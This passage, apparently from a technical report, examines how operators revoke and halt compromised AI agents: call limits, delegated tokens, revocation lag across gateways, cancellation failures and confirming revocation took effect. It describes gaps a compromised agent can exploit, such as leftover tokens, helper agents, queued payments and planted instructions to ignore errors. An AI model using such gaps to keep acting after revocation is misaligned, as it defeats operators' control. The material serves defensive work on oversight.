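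*most calls* = *call rate* × *copying delay* + *n* = 20 × 5 + 50 = 150

At 100 calls a second, the total would be 550. Parakhin avoids this by assuming that the issuer's own records are more consistent than the agents' copies. To get the bound of *n*, an operator has to satisfy that assumption by using a strongly consistent registry for renewals.

### Who keeps the count

The gateway has to store a call counter for each credential in storage that survives a restart, or every restart gives the agent another 50 calls. The agent cannot keep the count itself, and a signed token cannot carry it, because an agent could present the original token again after every call.

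A limit on the number of calls is simple to enforce when a credential works in only one place. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for agents that contact each other. The calling agent gets a one-time key from a central registry and exchanges it with the receiving agent for a token, which has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The receiver checks the count on every request. When the token runs out, the caller has to return to the registry, which can refuse to issue another key.

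The cost depends on how often that happens. For *m* requests with a limit of *n* per token, Syros and colleagues give the added time as

(*round trip to the registry* + *cryptography*) × *m*/*n*, with *m*/*n* rounded up

The cryptography took 7 milliseconds. With a 90-millisecond round trip, 100 requests took an extra 9.7 seconds at one request per token, about one second at ten, and 0.2 seconds at 50. In a test with agents in Asia and Europe and a limit of ten requests per token, the system added 0.165 seconds to a scheduling task that took about 50 seconds.

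The registry also limits how many one-time keys a caller can have. In one example, a calendar agent may receive 15 keys, each good for ten requests, for a total of 150 requests. An attacker who collects tokens early cannot exceed that total until the receiving agent's owner supplies more keys.

Calls are harder to count when a credential works at several gateways. If the eight gateways in the running example keep separate counts, a 50-call credential allows up to 400 calls. A central counter fixes this, but gateways must then send it a message for every call. A gateway could use the same message to check whether the operator has revoked the agent, and if it gets a current answer, it hardly needs the call limit.

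A central counter can also fail. HashiCorp's *local secret ids for vault approle auth method in performance replicated clusters* describes this problem in Vault, the company's software for managing credentials. An operator can limit a login credential to a set number of logins, such as 20. The primary cluster (a group of servers) keeps the count, so logins at a secondary cluster fail when the primary is down. Keeping the count at the secondary avoids this. In HashiCorp's test of that option, the login succeeds, but the credential's displayed limit is zero, which means unlimited in Vault, so the test does not show that the local count works. Each login in the examples also returns a token that lasts 768 hours, so a limit of 20 logins does little to stop an agent that can work for a month after just one.

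### Splitting the count between gateways

The gateways can avoid sending a message on every call by dividing the allowance in advance. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a counter that works this way. If a value of 40 must not fall below 10, three copies of the database might each get ten of the 30 units available to spend. Each copy spends its own units without contacting the others, and copies can transfer units when one runs short. A copy may have old information about the others, but its record of what it has spent or given away is always current, so the total spent cannot exceed the limit. In tests on the Riak database, this was much faster than coordinating every change.

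Splitting 50 calls evenly among eight gateways would give each one six, with two left over. An agent that uses only one gateway runs out after six calls unless that gateway obtains more from the others. The protection is the same, but a healthy agent may have to wait more often.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that some such division is unavoidable if agents are to keep working when the network splits. Suppose one call remains in a shared pool and the link between Frankfurt and Virginia fails. Neither side can tell whether the other has used the call. If both allow a call, the agent gets two instead of one, so at least one side has to refuse unless someone assigned the call beforehand.

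Zhu and Wang also describe how a lost reply can break a limit. Two workers are each allowed one payment. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply is lost, so the controlling software assumes the payment failed and returns A's allowance to the pool. B uses that allowance to pay again, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a limit of two. Their design counts A's allowance as used until there is proof of what happened, even if that means it can never be reused. They checked the design with model-checking software and with two processes that they deliberately crashed, not in a working deployment.

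Retries can also distort the count. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends that every attempt at the same operation carry the same identifier, so the system can recognise a repeat.

### Which calls the agent chooses

Parakhin's bound applies separately to each capability, or permission, so an agent with ten permissions and a 50-call credential for each could make 500 calls after its revocation. Limits also add up when a task involves several agents. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, two purchasing agents may each buy one item and together buy two, exceeding the task's overall limit. To enforce that limit, the system has to reserve part of a shared allowance before each purchase.

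Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent can also use its remaining calls for whatever does the most harm. A limit on calls treats 50 harmless reads the same as 50 large payments. Zhu and Wang's design can also limit money, disclosures to particular recipients or units of risk, so an operator could let a purchasing agent spend at most $500 between renewals. This works for payments because the request includes the amount. It is less useful for database commands because the gateway would have to work out the possible damage before running them.

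For the most dangerous calls, the operator can limit each credential to one call. The agent then needs a new credential from the issuer for each payment or deletion, and the issuer can refuse as soon as its records show the revocation. This adds about as much overhead as introspection on every such call, and the agent cannot make these calls when it cannot get a new credential from the issuer. A credential obtained just before the revocation still allows one payment.

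## Delegated tokens and work already under way

By the time an operator revokes a compromised agent's token, the agent may no longer need it. It may have exchanged the token for others, given other agents copies with narrower permissions, or started jobs that run without checking a token again. Suppose the agent in the running example handles purchasing and, an hour before the revocation, gave a helper agent access to a supplier's ordering system and scheduled a payment for midnight. Revoking the purchasing agent's token may not stop the orders or the payment.

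### How an agent passes on its authority

An agent can get a token for another agent through a standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. It presents its own token to the issuer and receives a new one with fewer permissions. The new token can name both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it, so an operator can tell from the logs which agent acted for which user. South notes that going through the issuer simplifies revocation but adds latency. Because the issuer handles every exchange, it can record which token came from which and revoke them together. The standard does not require this, so an operator should check whether revoking the first token also revokes those exchanged for it.

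Other token formats, such as macaroons and Biscuit, let an agent narrow a token without contacting the issuer. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions and a code that authenticates them. The issuer computes the first code with a secret key *K*, and each added restriction produces a new code:

*code 0* = HMAC(*K*, *identifier*)

*code 1* = HMAC(*code 0*, *restriction 1*)

*code 2* = HMAC(*code 1*, *restriction 2*)

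HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a text. Nobody can compute the result without the key, or work out the key from the result. An agent passes on only the latest code. The agent that receives code 2 can use it as the key for a third restriction, but it cannot remove the second without code 1. A gateway that has *K* recomputes the series and compares the final code. Biscuit uses digital signatures for the same purpose, so its gateways need only a public key.

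An agent that starts 50 helpers can therefore give each one access to a single folder without sending the issuer 50 requests. But the issuer has no record of these tokens, so it cannot list them or notify the agents that hold them. Every copy contains the original identifier, so the issuer can still revoke them all with one entry on the revocation list if the gateways look that identifier up. Revoking a single helper's copy is harder. Biscuit gives each narrowing step its own identifier, but someone still has to report that identifier to the issuer.

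### Revocation along a three-level chain

Suppose a planning agent delegates to a research agent at a second company, which delegates to a booking agent at a third. Each company has its own issuer and eight gateways, with the same delays as in the running example. Once a minute, the second issuer downloads the first issuer's revocation list, and the third downloads the second's. Each then revokes any tokens it granted because of a token that has since been revoked.

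The operator revokes the *root grant*, the planning agent's original permission, on which the other two depend. All of the first company's gateways refuse the planning agent within 95 seconds. The second issuer also receives the revocation within 95 seconds, but its own list then takes up to another 95 seconds to reach its gateways. The third company adds up to 95 seconds more.

| Agent | Longest lag, issuer to issuer | Average lag, issuer to issuer | Longest lag, expiry only | Longest lag, every gateway checks the root grant |
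|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 95 s | 71 s | 905 s | 95 s |
| Research | 190 s | 118 s | 1,805 s | 95 s |
| Booking | 285 s | 166 s | 2,705 s | 95 s |

At 20 calls a second, the booking agent could make 5,700 calls if the revocation travels down the chain, and 1,900 if its gateways check the root grant themselves. A single fault can also affect more agents when the revocation travels down the chain. If the second issuer misses one download, the research and booking agents both keep their access for another minute.

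The figures in the expiry column are for the case where no issuer passes on revocations and each one grants a full 15-minute token to any agent with an unexpired token from the level above. An agent can make the exchange just before the old token expires, so each level adds 900 seconds. Issuers could prevent this by making each new token expire no later than the one it came from, which would reduce the longest lag to 905 seconds at every level. The figures also depend on the second and third issuers granting no refresh tokens, because the research and booking agents could use those to renew their access indefinitely.

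Checking the root grant everywhere looks clearly better on these figures, but it is harder to arrange. The third company's gateways have to trust and contact an issuer that belongs to the first, and an outage of that issuer affects all three companies. If the gateways use introspection instead of a list, the first company can also see what the other companies' agents are doing. Checking only the root would miss a revocation of the research agent's own grant, so the gateway has to check every level above the caller (three lists here), as with heartbeats sent down a hierarchy.

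### The OpenID Foundation's proposals

In an October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, South calls revocation in delegation chains "largely unsolved". If a user revokes the main agent's access, South sees no clear way to immediately revoke the tokens that agents have narrowed offline and passed on. A root check would solve this where all the gateways trust one issuer. But in one of his examples, a financial adviser agent collects data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency that have no identity provider in common.

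Besides the Shared Signals Framework, South points to OpenID Provider Commands, a protocol that lets an identity provider send a service a direct, verifiable instruction, such as "Unauthorize", to end an account's session. He also mentions work on a shared profile that would require companies' systems to end sessions reliably. These measures should help with tokens that pass through an issuer, but they are less useful for a token narrowed offline, because the provider has to know where to send the command and may not know which services will receive that token.

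South also recommends call limits because nobody can guarantee timely revocation across a whole delegation chain. A limit holds across the chain only if calls made with any copy of a token count toward the same total.

South's last proposal is to delete the compromised agent's identity. An agent whose tokens are all revoked may still have its registration and its trust relationships with other services, which he regards as a dormant threat. He would delete the identity at the central provider, notify every connected service, remove the agent from their access lists, and transfer or close whatever it owns. His example is an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee in the HR, IT and benefits systems. Deleting the identity seems right for a confirmed compromise but is drastic for a suspected one, since reversing it could mean setting the agent up again in every system.

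### Removing one delegation and keeping another

Revoking everything below an agent can disrupt work that is still authorized. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate to a shared calendar agent, which delegates to an email agent. If the operator withdraws the scheduling agent's delegation and the issuer then revokes every agent below it, the billing agent loses the use of the calendar and email agents, although its own delegation is still valid.

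Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority. They draw delegations as arrows in a graph that starts from one or more trusted roots. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. If *G* is the whole graph, *e* is the withdrawn delegation, and reach means the set of agents that valid paths lead to, then

*agents to revoke* = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

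In the example, the calendar and email agents are still reachable through billing, so the set is empty. A computer can find the set by tracing the graph twice, once with the delegation and once without it.

Software that handles several withdrawals one at a time can miss agents that should lose access. If the operator withdraws both delegations to the calendar agent, each separate calculation still counts the other delegation as valid, so no agent loses access. The software has to remove both arrows before tracing the graph. In a test on random graphs with 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals, combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. That rate depends on how the test chose its graphs and sets, but an operator closing down a whole project would withdraw several delegations at once.

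VERA also lets a gateway verify which agents keep their authority and which lose it without contacting a central service. The issuer sends a proof containing a valid path for each agent that keeps its authority. For each agent that loses it, the proof includes a signed list of every delegation that agent had accepted. Without those lists, a dishonest issuer could hide a surviving delegation and make it look as though an agent had lost its authority. In one test, the verifier rejected all 40 attempts to do this.

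In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They recorded 2,000 delegations and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. In a selected set of 320 withdrawals, the affected agent also had authority by another path.

| Method | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Agents that rightly kept their access |
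|---|---|---|
| VERA | 1,960 of 1,960 | 320 of 320 |
| Revoke everything below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% | 0 of 320 |
| Revoke only within one company | 49.0% | Not given |

The third method instead revoked too little. In all 880 cases where agents at another company should have lost their authority, some of those agents kept it.

VERA's perfect score was nearly guaranteed, because the experiment defined the correct result by VERA's own formula. The score shows that the software implements the formula correctly. The other methods' failures are more informative, as is the finding that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with more than one source of authority. The 20 repeats produced the same graphs each time, so the experiment covers 25 distinct cases, all from workflows that the researchers chose. They also found steps with several predecessors in 31 of 47 graphs from other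 developers' LangGraph applications, but a step that follows two others does not necessarily receive authority from both.

The method adds little delay. With 2,000 agents, finding the set took about 2 milliseconds and verifying the proof took 464 milliseconds. A gateway does this once per revocation, not on every call. If the time grows in proportion to the number of agents, the running example's 10,000 agents would take about 2.3 seconds, which is small compared with a 95-second lag. VERA does not speed up the delivery of revocations, which is outside its scope.

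VERA's formula fits a withdrawn delegation better than a compromised agent. If the calendar agent is compromised, the operator has to revoke all of its authority, including what it holds through billing. The formula also applies only when any one delegation is sufficient. An agent that needs approval from both scheduling and billing should lose its authority when either withdraws approval.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

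An operator can also stop the agent itself, by halting its model's output or ending its process, but its tokens may remain valid. Revoking the agent's authority only makes gateways refuse its tokens, so the agent may keep running and try its other credentials.

OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system that does this covers all research jobs that run the company's models, including agents in training and evaluation, and their output also stops if the system goes down.

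According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), a monitor sends Control Room the identifier of a suspicious job, and the software that runs the model then refuses the job's next request for output. The 35-second delay comes from a cache in this permission check. OpenAI therefore has its own lag in revoking permission to run a model, which it aims to eliminate.

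Stopping an agent's output does not by itself cancel its access tokens or queued work. The table applies OpenAI's 35-second figure and the running example's revocation list to an agent that has already started other work.

| What is still active | After halting the model | After revoking the token |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that the model chooses | End within 35 s | End within 95 s |
| A script the agent started, using the same token | Continues | Loses access within 95 s |
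| A thief's copy of the token | Still works | Stops working within 95 s |
| Other tokens given to helper agents | Still work | Still work, unless the issuer revokes them too |
| A payment already in a queue | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, unless the payment service checks again |

An operator should do both at once, because halting the model is faster here but does not stop a thief.

Stopping one agent may not stop the tools it has called. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several agent frameworks. A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, attempts to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed", and has no command to cancel all tasks at once. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents can cancel asynchronous tools, which pause while they wait for something, but not synchronous ones, which run straight through. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a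 message keep working on it.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports tests of cancellation and timeouts in six frameworks. The JavaScript version of LangGraph acknowledged a cancellation, but the work still took effect afterwards. In CrewAI, the timeout error appeared only after the work had finished and taken effect. An operator who sees "cancelled" or "timed out" therefore cannot assume that the work had no effect.

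### A job that outlives all three controls

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an agent's work can still go ahead even though cancellation, revocation and shutdown all succeed. A remote worker serves two independent sources of authority, A and B. A task under A puts a message in a durable queue, which keeps messages until they are handled, and makes a reservation with an outside provider, such as a hold on a customer's card.

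The operator then shuts down A. The task service confirms the cancellation, the issuer revokes the token that started the task, and the agent's process exits. But the message is still in the queue. The worker picks it up and turns the reservation into a payment.

Shutting down the worker would prevent the payment but would also stop its work for B. VERA's formula would keep the worker because B still supports it, but the formula does not determine what happens to the job the worker received from A. If the worker finishes that job simply because it still has some valid authority, it will be carrying out A's instructions after A has been revoked.

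### Closing one source of authority

Zhu and Wang's solution starts with a *cut* at the issuer. Each source of authority has a version number, and the cut permanently retires the current version, so nobody can use that version to obtain, delegate or widen a permission. The cut does not affect permissions that agents already hold, because other providers may not have received notice of it yet.

Each provider therefore adds a *barrier* at the point where it accepts an effect, such as a payment. The provider then refuses any effect that relies on the retired version, even if it accepted the job or made the reservation earlier. This deals with the check-then-act race for everything that depends on A. The provider uses the order of entries in its own log to decide what came before the barrier, so its clock does not have to agree with the issuer's.

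If the provider accepted an effect before the barrier, that effect stands, even if it came after the cut. The provider has to issue a signed receipt for it so that the operator knows which payments to examine, but reversing a payment is a separate job.

A job shared by A and B can continue without A's authority if B's alone would have been enough to authorise it. The system checks that B's authority is current, then replaces A's with B's in one indivisible step. The job must not change or expand in the process. If the job needed both A's and B's authority, it has to stop.

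### Messages in transit

Two providers can each truthfully report that they have no work left while a message is in transit between them, because the receiving provider has not yet accepted it. An operator who combines the two reports would wrongly conclude that A's work is over.

To prevent this, Zhu and Wang give each transfer a unique identifier. The cut fixes the list of transfers already sent under A, and each one must end in exactly one way. The receiver accepts it as part of a job that it reports on, a barrier refuses it, or it expires under a deadline that someone enforces. The shutdown is complete only if

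*identifiers sent before the cut* = *identifiers accepted, refused or expired*

Comparing totals would not be enough, because they would still match if one message went missing and the system counted another twice. Even after a transfer is accepted, the job it becomes part of must still end or move to B's authority.

### The three verdicts

A shutdown can have one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that A can cause no new effect at any of the listed providers, and that every effect accepted before a barrier has a receipt.
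- *Not quiescent* means that there is evidence of something still open, such as an unhandled message.
- *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because a provider does not respond.

If some work is known to be open and evidence is also missing, the verdict is "not quiescent". Waiting never changes a verdict to "quiescent". The timeline below is an invented example with a payment provider, an email service and the shared worker.

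| Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The issuer makes the cut while a message is still in the queue | Not quiescent |
| 2 s | The payment provider, which has no barrier yet, accepts a payment under A | Not quiescent |
| 6 s | The payment provider adds its barrier and issues a receipt for that payment | Not quiescent |
| 8 s | The worker takes the message and tries to charge the reserved card, but the provider refuses and releases the reservation | Not quiescent |
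| 9 s | The worker reports that the job has ended, but the email service has not reported | Indeterminate |
| 30 s | The email service confirms its barrier and has no work left under A | Quiescent |

The payment at 2 seconds went through although the issuer had already revoked the token. If the email service had never replied, the verdict would have stayed "indeterminate". Zhu and Wang argue that no better verdict is possible when a provider offers no way to check or block its work, because an operator would see the same thing whether or not an effect was still to come.

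A "quiescent" verdict also depends on a complete list of providers. If the agent has scheduled a job with an unlisted service, that job can still run. An operator could reduce this risk by allowing agents to reach only listed services.

### What the tests show

Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 cases on one computer. In the central comparison, a separate worker process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the effect anyway.

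| Controls | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut and barrier, with a restart or an outdated process | 2 | Refused in both |

The other ten cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and moving a job to B's authority. All 17 cases had the expected outcome. A separately written checker produced the same results from the recorded events. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered, for example so that a message was sent after the cut. The researchers recalculated the records' digital fingerprints after each change, so the checker had to find the inconsistency in the events themselves.

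The comparison is good evidence that the barrier caused the difference in results, because the worker attempted the same kind of late effect each time and only the controls differed. The number of cases matters less than usual because the software follows fixed rules, so the result should not vary by chance.

The researchers wrote the software, chose the cases, decided the right outcomes and made the alterations, so an operator couldn't expect the scores of 17 out of 17 and 44 out of 44 to hold elsewhere. A suite like this can show that the software follows their design in the situations they thought of, but it can't reveal a situation they overlooked. If they misunderstood something about how agents or providers behave, both the software and the checker could contain the same mistake.

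The tests also involved no real provider, credential or payment. "Effects" were entries in a local file, and names such as MCP and A2A only labelled types of service. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this and make no claim about how real services would perform. They prove that the design never wrongly gives a "quiescent" verdict, but the proof assumes that the list of providers is complete and that the barriers work.

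Those assumptions are the main obstacle to using the design. In both MCP and A2A, cancellation is a request and doesn't guarantee that the underlying work has stopped, so an operator would need each provider to add a barrier and issue receipts. Until providers do so, the accurate verdict for many shutdowns would be "indeterminate". Operators can still build barriers into their own payment and deletion tools, where a late effect would do the most harm.

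## Confirming that a revocation has taken effect

An operator who has revoked a compromised agent's token needs to know when the agent has lost access. In the running example, the issuer's console shows success within milliseconds, but the slowest gateway may accept the token for another 95 seconds, or longer if a download fails. If the operator starts restoring a damaged database in that time, the agent may damage it again.

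### What a success message confirms

A success message may mean only that the issuer has accepted the request. Microsoft warns that after someone revokes a user's sign-in sessions, there may be "a small delay of a few minutes" before the tokens are revoked. Okta's *Revoke User Sign In Sessions* describes an automated action that appears to make the same request through Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's programming interface. The description of the action's output field, "Are All Sessions Revoked?", includes the same warning. An incident script that waits for this field to return "true" may move to its next step a few minutes too early.

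An issuer can also report success without revoking anything. Under the OAuth revocation standard, it returns the same success code for an invalid token as for one it has just revoked. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that this is because an invalid token needs no revoking. If an operator's script cuts off the last character of the agent's token, the issuer doesn't recognise the shortened token and reports success, but the full token remains valid.

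A delivery receipt for a revocation event has a similar weakness. The standard for push delivery, *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* by Backman, Jones and colleagues, tells the recipient to check and store each event, then acknowledge it immediately, before processing it further. This keeps the sender from waiting, but it means the receipt normally comes before any gateway refuses the token. The standard adds that these events "are not commands", so a recipient may ignore the ones that don't interest it.

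### Six stages from the issuer to the effect

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues divide the path of a revocation into six stages. In their design, relays called receivers pass revocation events from the issuer to the gateways they serve.

| Stage | What has happened | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C0, committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Issuer |
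| C1, queued | The sender has stored a signed event for delivery | Sender |
| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed delivery | Sender |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified and stored the event | Receiver |
| C4, enforced | Every gateway has stored the refusal and sent a receipt | Gateways |
| C5, effect prevented | No effect has come through any gateway during a set period | The file store, database or other system where effects would appear |

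They count a revocation as complete when

*the issuer has recorded it* **and** *every gateway has enforced it* **and** *no effect has occurred during the set period*

This test checks only whether a gateway refuses the token, regardless of how the revocation reached it. It leaves out queueing, acknowledgement and storage because they are only steps towards enforcement.

Liu and colleagues check the last condition by looking for new files and database rows instead of relying on the gateways' replies, because a faulty gateway might report that it refused a request it had let through.

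A "complete" verdict covers only a fixed list of gateways and calls over a fixed period. A test server that nobody added to the list could keep accepting the token without changing the verdict.

### Why delivery records are not enough

Suppose an operator can see only the first four stages, up to when the receiver stores the event. In one case, the receiver passes the event to all its gateways, and they refuse the agent's calls. In another, the connection from the receiver to one gateway has failed, so that gateway accepts a call and the agent's payment goes through. The operator's records are identical in both cases, so any rule that declares the revocation complete or incomplete from those records alone will be wrong in one of them.

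This proof does not apply if the operator can rely on a stronger assumption, such as a deadline after which a gateway without fresh information refuses all calls. If the gateways in the running example stop using a revocation list 180 seconds after downloading it, the operator can wait 215 seconds after the revocation. By then, every gateway either has a list that includes the revocation or refuses all calls. Without an age limit on the list, the wait is 905 seconds plus any clock leeway, by which time the agent's last access token has expired.

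Waiting takes little effort and needs no receipts, but it depends on every gateway having the right settings and a reasonably accurate clock. Receipts usually let the operator confirm enforcement much sooner, after about 71 seconds on average.

### Cutting one receiver off from its gateways

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a receiver stores a revocation but cannot pass it on. They used 16 AWS servers in one Region, eight of which ran gateways. The others ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server, used as the issuer), Keycloak's database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, the program that made the calls and the program that controlled the fault. Receiver A served four of the gateways and receiver B served the other four.

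In each phase of the test, they opened a Keycloak session, logged out to revoke it, and sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call would write a file or a database row if a gateway allowed it. To create the fault, they added a firewall rule that blocked only receiver B's messages to its gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the calls could still reach all eight gateways. In a recovery phase, they removed the rule and repeated the steps.

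The experiment had 30 blocks of three phases each, alternating whether the normal phase or the fault came first. Repeating all 30 blocks on a second set of 16 servers gave exactly the same totals.

| Phase | Calls allowed, per deployment | Stored by receiver B | Receipts from B's gateways, per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 0 of 6,750 | Yes | 4 |
| B's onward path cut | 3,360 of 6,750 | Yes | 0 |
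| Path restored | 0 of 6,750 | Yes | 4 |

During the fault, receiver B acknowledged and stored the revocation in every block, so the sender recorded a successful delivery. But B's four gateways allowed all 112 calls that reached them in each block, and every call wrote its file or row.

The share of calls that succeeded, 49.78%, reflects how the researchers distributed the calls and is not a failure rate. They assigned calls to the gateways in rotation, so 112 of the 225 went to gateways behind receiver B. If B had served only two of the eight gateways, the share would have been about 25%. For the same reason, the 60 identical blocks are not 60 independent samples, and Liu and colleagues do not treat them as such. The experiment does not show how often a fault like this occurs in practice.

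There is strong evidence that the blocked path caused the delay. The token kept working only at the gateways behind that path, and it stopped working there once the researchers removed the block. A general outage would not produce that pattern.

The researchers wrote the receivers and gateways themselves, and Keycloak's event feature was still experimental. To see whether their gateway code was responsible, they replaced it with two copies of Open Policy Agent, an independently written program for access decisions, and blocked updates to one copy. That copy again allowed all 112 of its calls. This test ran on a single machine.

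### An agent that chose its own calls

A fixed set of calls does not show how an agent reacts to a refusal, so Liu and colleagues ran an unmodified agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model, from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that require tools. The agent attempted ten file and database tasks twice in each of three conditions. One condition had no revocation. In the other two, the test software revoked the agent's access after its first tool call and waited for both receivers to verify the event before giving the agent the result of that call.

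| | Gateways enforce the revocation | Event stored but not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs in which the agent made later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Later calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

In the runs with later calls, the agent made about two such calls per run when the gateways refused them and about 19 when they did not. The difference between 31 and 344 therefore partly reflects how quickly this agent gave up. It was attempting ordinary tasks, and an agent following planted instructions to ignore errors would probably have kept trying, as one of Deochake's workers did.

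The 145 effects are evidence that a live agent can keep changing files and databases after a receiver has stored the agent's revocation. They are a poor basis for estimating exposure elsewhere, because the test used one model on one machine, and the agent completed its task in only four of the 60 runs.

### Which evidence to wait for

Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitor that collects gateway receipts and checks for effects. Its verdict on a revocation is "complete" (for the listed gateways, calls and period), "partial", "indeterminate" or "violated". A "violated" verdict stands even if a missing receipt arrives later, because the receipt cannot undo the effect.

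They compared the monitor with two simpler rules in eight cases, only one of which was complete.

| Rule for declaring a revocation complete | Correctly declared complete | Wrongly declared complete |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver has stored the event | 1 | 7 |
| Every gateway has sent a receipt | 1 | 5 |
| Receipts, and no effects during the full period | 1 | 0 |

The monitor was almost certain to perform best, because the researchers chose the cases and judged them by the same definition of completeness that the monitor applies. The receipt rule's mistakes are more informative. In three of the five cases, the evidence showed a violation. In the other two, the period had not ended or evidence about effects was missing, so the agent might have done nothing wrong.

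Receipts from every gateway are good evidence that the token no longer works. To find out what the agent did before that, the operator still has to look for the effects of its actions. The operator also has to check queued payments separately.

Collecting receipts seems worthwhile in the running example, since eight per revocation is a trivial load. Larger systems would need faster storage. The monitor took 3.8 seconds to store receipts from 1,024 gateways and about ten seconds to store 10,000 observations of effects, and Liu and colleagues say a production version would have to write records in batches or use a different store.

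An operator also needs a plan for missing receipts. Liu and colleagues suggest that high-impact workflows could pause new tool calls until the receipts arrive, check each call directly, or end the affected tasks.

### Repairing a lost revocation

If a receiver stores a revocation but fails to pass it on, the sender has no reason to resend it. Backman and colleagues advise senders not to resend an event unless they suspect that delivery failed, and say that receivers must not rely on getting an event again after acknowledging it.

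Adding polling as a second delivery method does not necessarily help. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a receiver polled Keycloak for new events instead of waiting for a push. It got the revocation, and its gateway then refused all 225 calls. But Keycloak stops treating a pushed event as pending once a receiver acknowledges it, so polling would not recover the event that receiver B acknowledged but failed to pass on.

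The sender could keep the event pending until the gateways have sent their receipts. It could also resend the event if a receipt is missing, or the gateways could read revocations from a separate source. The revocation list in the running example is one such source, because a gateway that misses one edition gets the revocation from the next.

Repairing a missed revocation requires extra messages. Liu and colleagues simulated ten revocation methods with 1,000 gateways, while a fault blocked the operator's usual path to some of them. To pass, a method had to meet every requirement set in advance, which meant delivering an explicit revocation to every gateway, leaving evidence that others could check, and staying within limits on stale calls (those accepted after the revocation), refusals of legitimate calls, messages and data.

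Only two kinds of method passed with 20% of the gateways blocked. In one, gateways checked a signed log every ten seconds. The other combined direct messages with repair through other gateways and a readable log.

| Gateways blocked | Method | Stale calls per gateway | Messages per gateway (limit 8.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Signed log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 20% | Direct messages and repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
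| 50% | Signed log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Direct messages and repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |

Repair reduced stale calls by 98% at the lower level of blocking but came close to the message limit. At 50% blocking it exceeded the limit, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure. An operator protecting a payment tool might well disagree, because sending three or four extra messages to each gateway would prevent about 49 stale calls there.

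Some methods also failed the requirements even though they do end access. Token expiry failed because it involves no explicit revocation and leaves no evidence that one took effect. Checking every call with the issuer failed for the same reasons and also used 600 messages per gateway. These results come from simplified models of each method, not real products.

### The completion notice in Global Token Revocation

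In Parecki's draft of Global Token Revocation, the proposed request for revoking all of a user's tokens, the issuer's success code means only that revocation has begun. The issuer must revoke the user's refresh tokens and require a new sign-in before it issues more tokens, but it doesn't have to revoke access tokens. A security team could therefore receive the success code even though every access token will remain valid until it expires. The team does get an error if it names a user the issuer has no record of, whereas an operator who submits a damaged token under the OAuth revocation standard does not.

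In February 2026, Parecki added an optional completion notice to the draft. After the issuer revokes all of the user's tokens and enforces the new sign-in, it can send a "session revoked" event to whoever made the request. A security team's tool could wait for this notice before closing an incident. The draft includes no standard way for an issuer to advertise that it sends these notices, so the team would have to check the issuer's documentation.

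Liu and colleagues point out that the notice covers only the issuer's side. The issuer can send it without getting receipts from the gateways or checking whether the revocation has had any effect. An issuer of signed tokens could make the notice more useful by sending it only after the user's last access token has expired. With the tokens in the running example, that would take at most 15 minutes.

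Parecki's draft is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed. It expired in August 2026, and by late November he had not published a newer version. Operators cannot yet rely on products to send completion notices.

### Measuring the revocation lag

An operator who gets no receipts can still measure how long a revoked token keeps working. Leon did this from outside with deleted Google API keys. An operator can test more thoroughly by calling each of their own gateways directly.

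1. Create a test agent whose token has the same issuer, format and lifetime as the real ones but allows only one harmless call. Check that every gateway accepts it.
2. From each region where agents run, call every gateway at a fixed rate and log the time and result of each call.
3. Soon after the issuer has created the token, revoke it with the same console or script that staff would use in an incident, and note the time.
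4. Keep calling until the token has expired, and record the last accepted call at each gateway.
5. Repeat the test at random times.
6. Report the longest lag, the median and the range, along with the number of trials and the time between calls.

When testing revocation, the operator should revoke the token early in its lifetime, because expiry also ends access. If the operator revokes a 15-minute token after 14 minutes, a gateway that never checks for revocation will appear to take one minute to apply it. Revoking the token after one minute makes the missing check obvious, because the gateway keeps accepting the token for another 14 minutes.

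Tests should start at random times because the lag depends on how soon the next list and the next download are due. A test that always starts on the hour might always fall just before a download and make the system look faster than it is.

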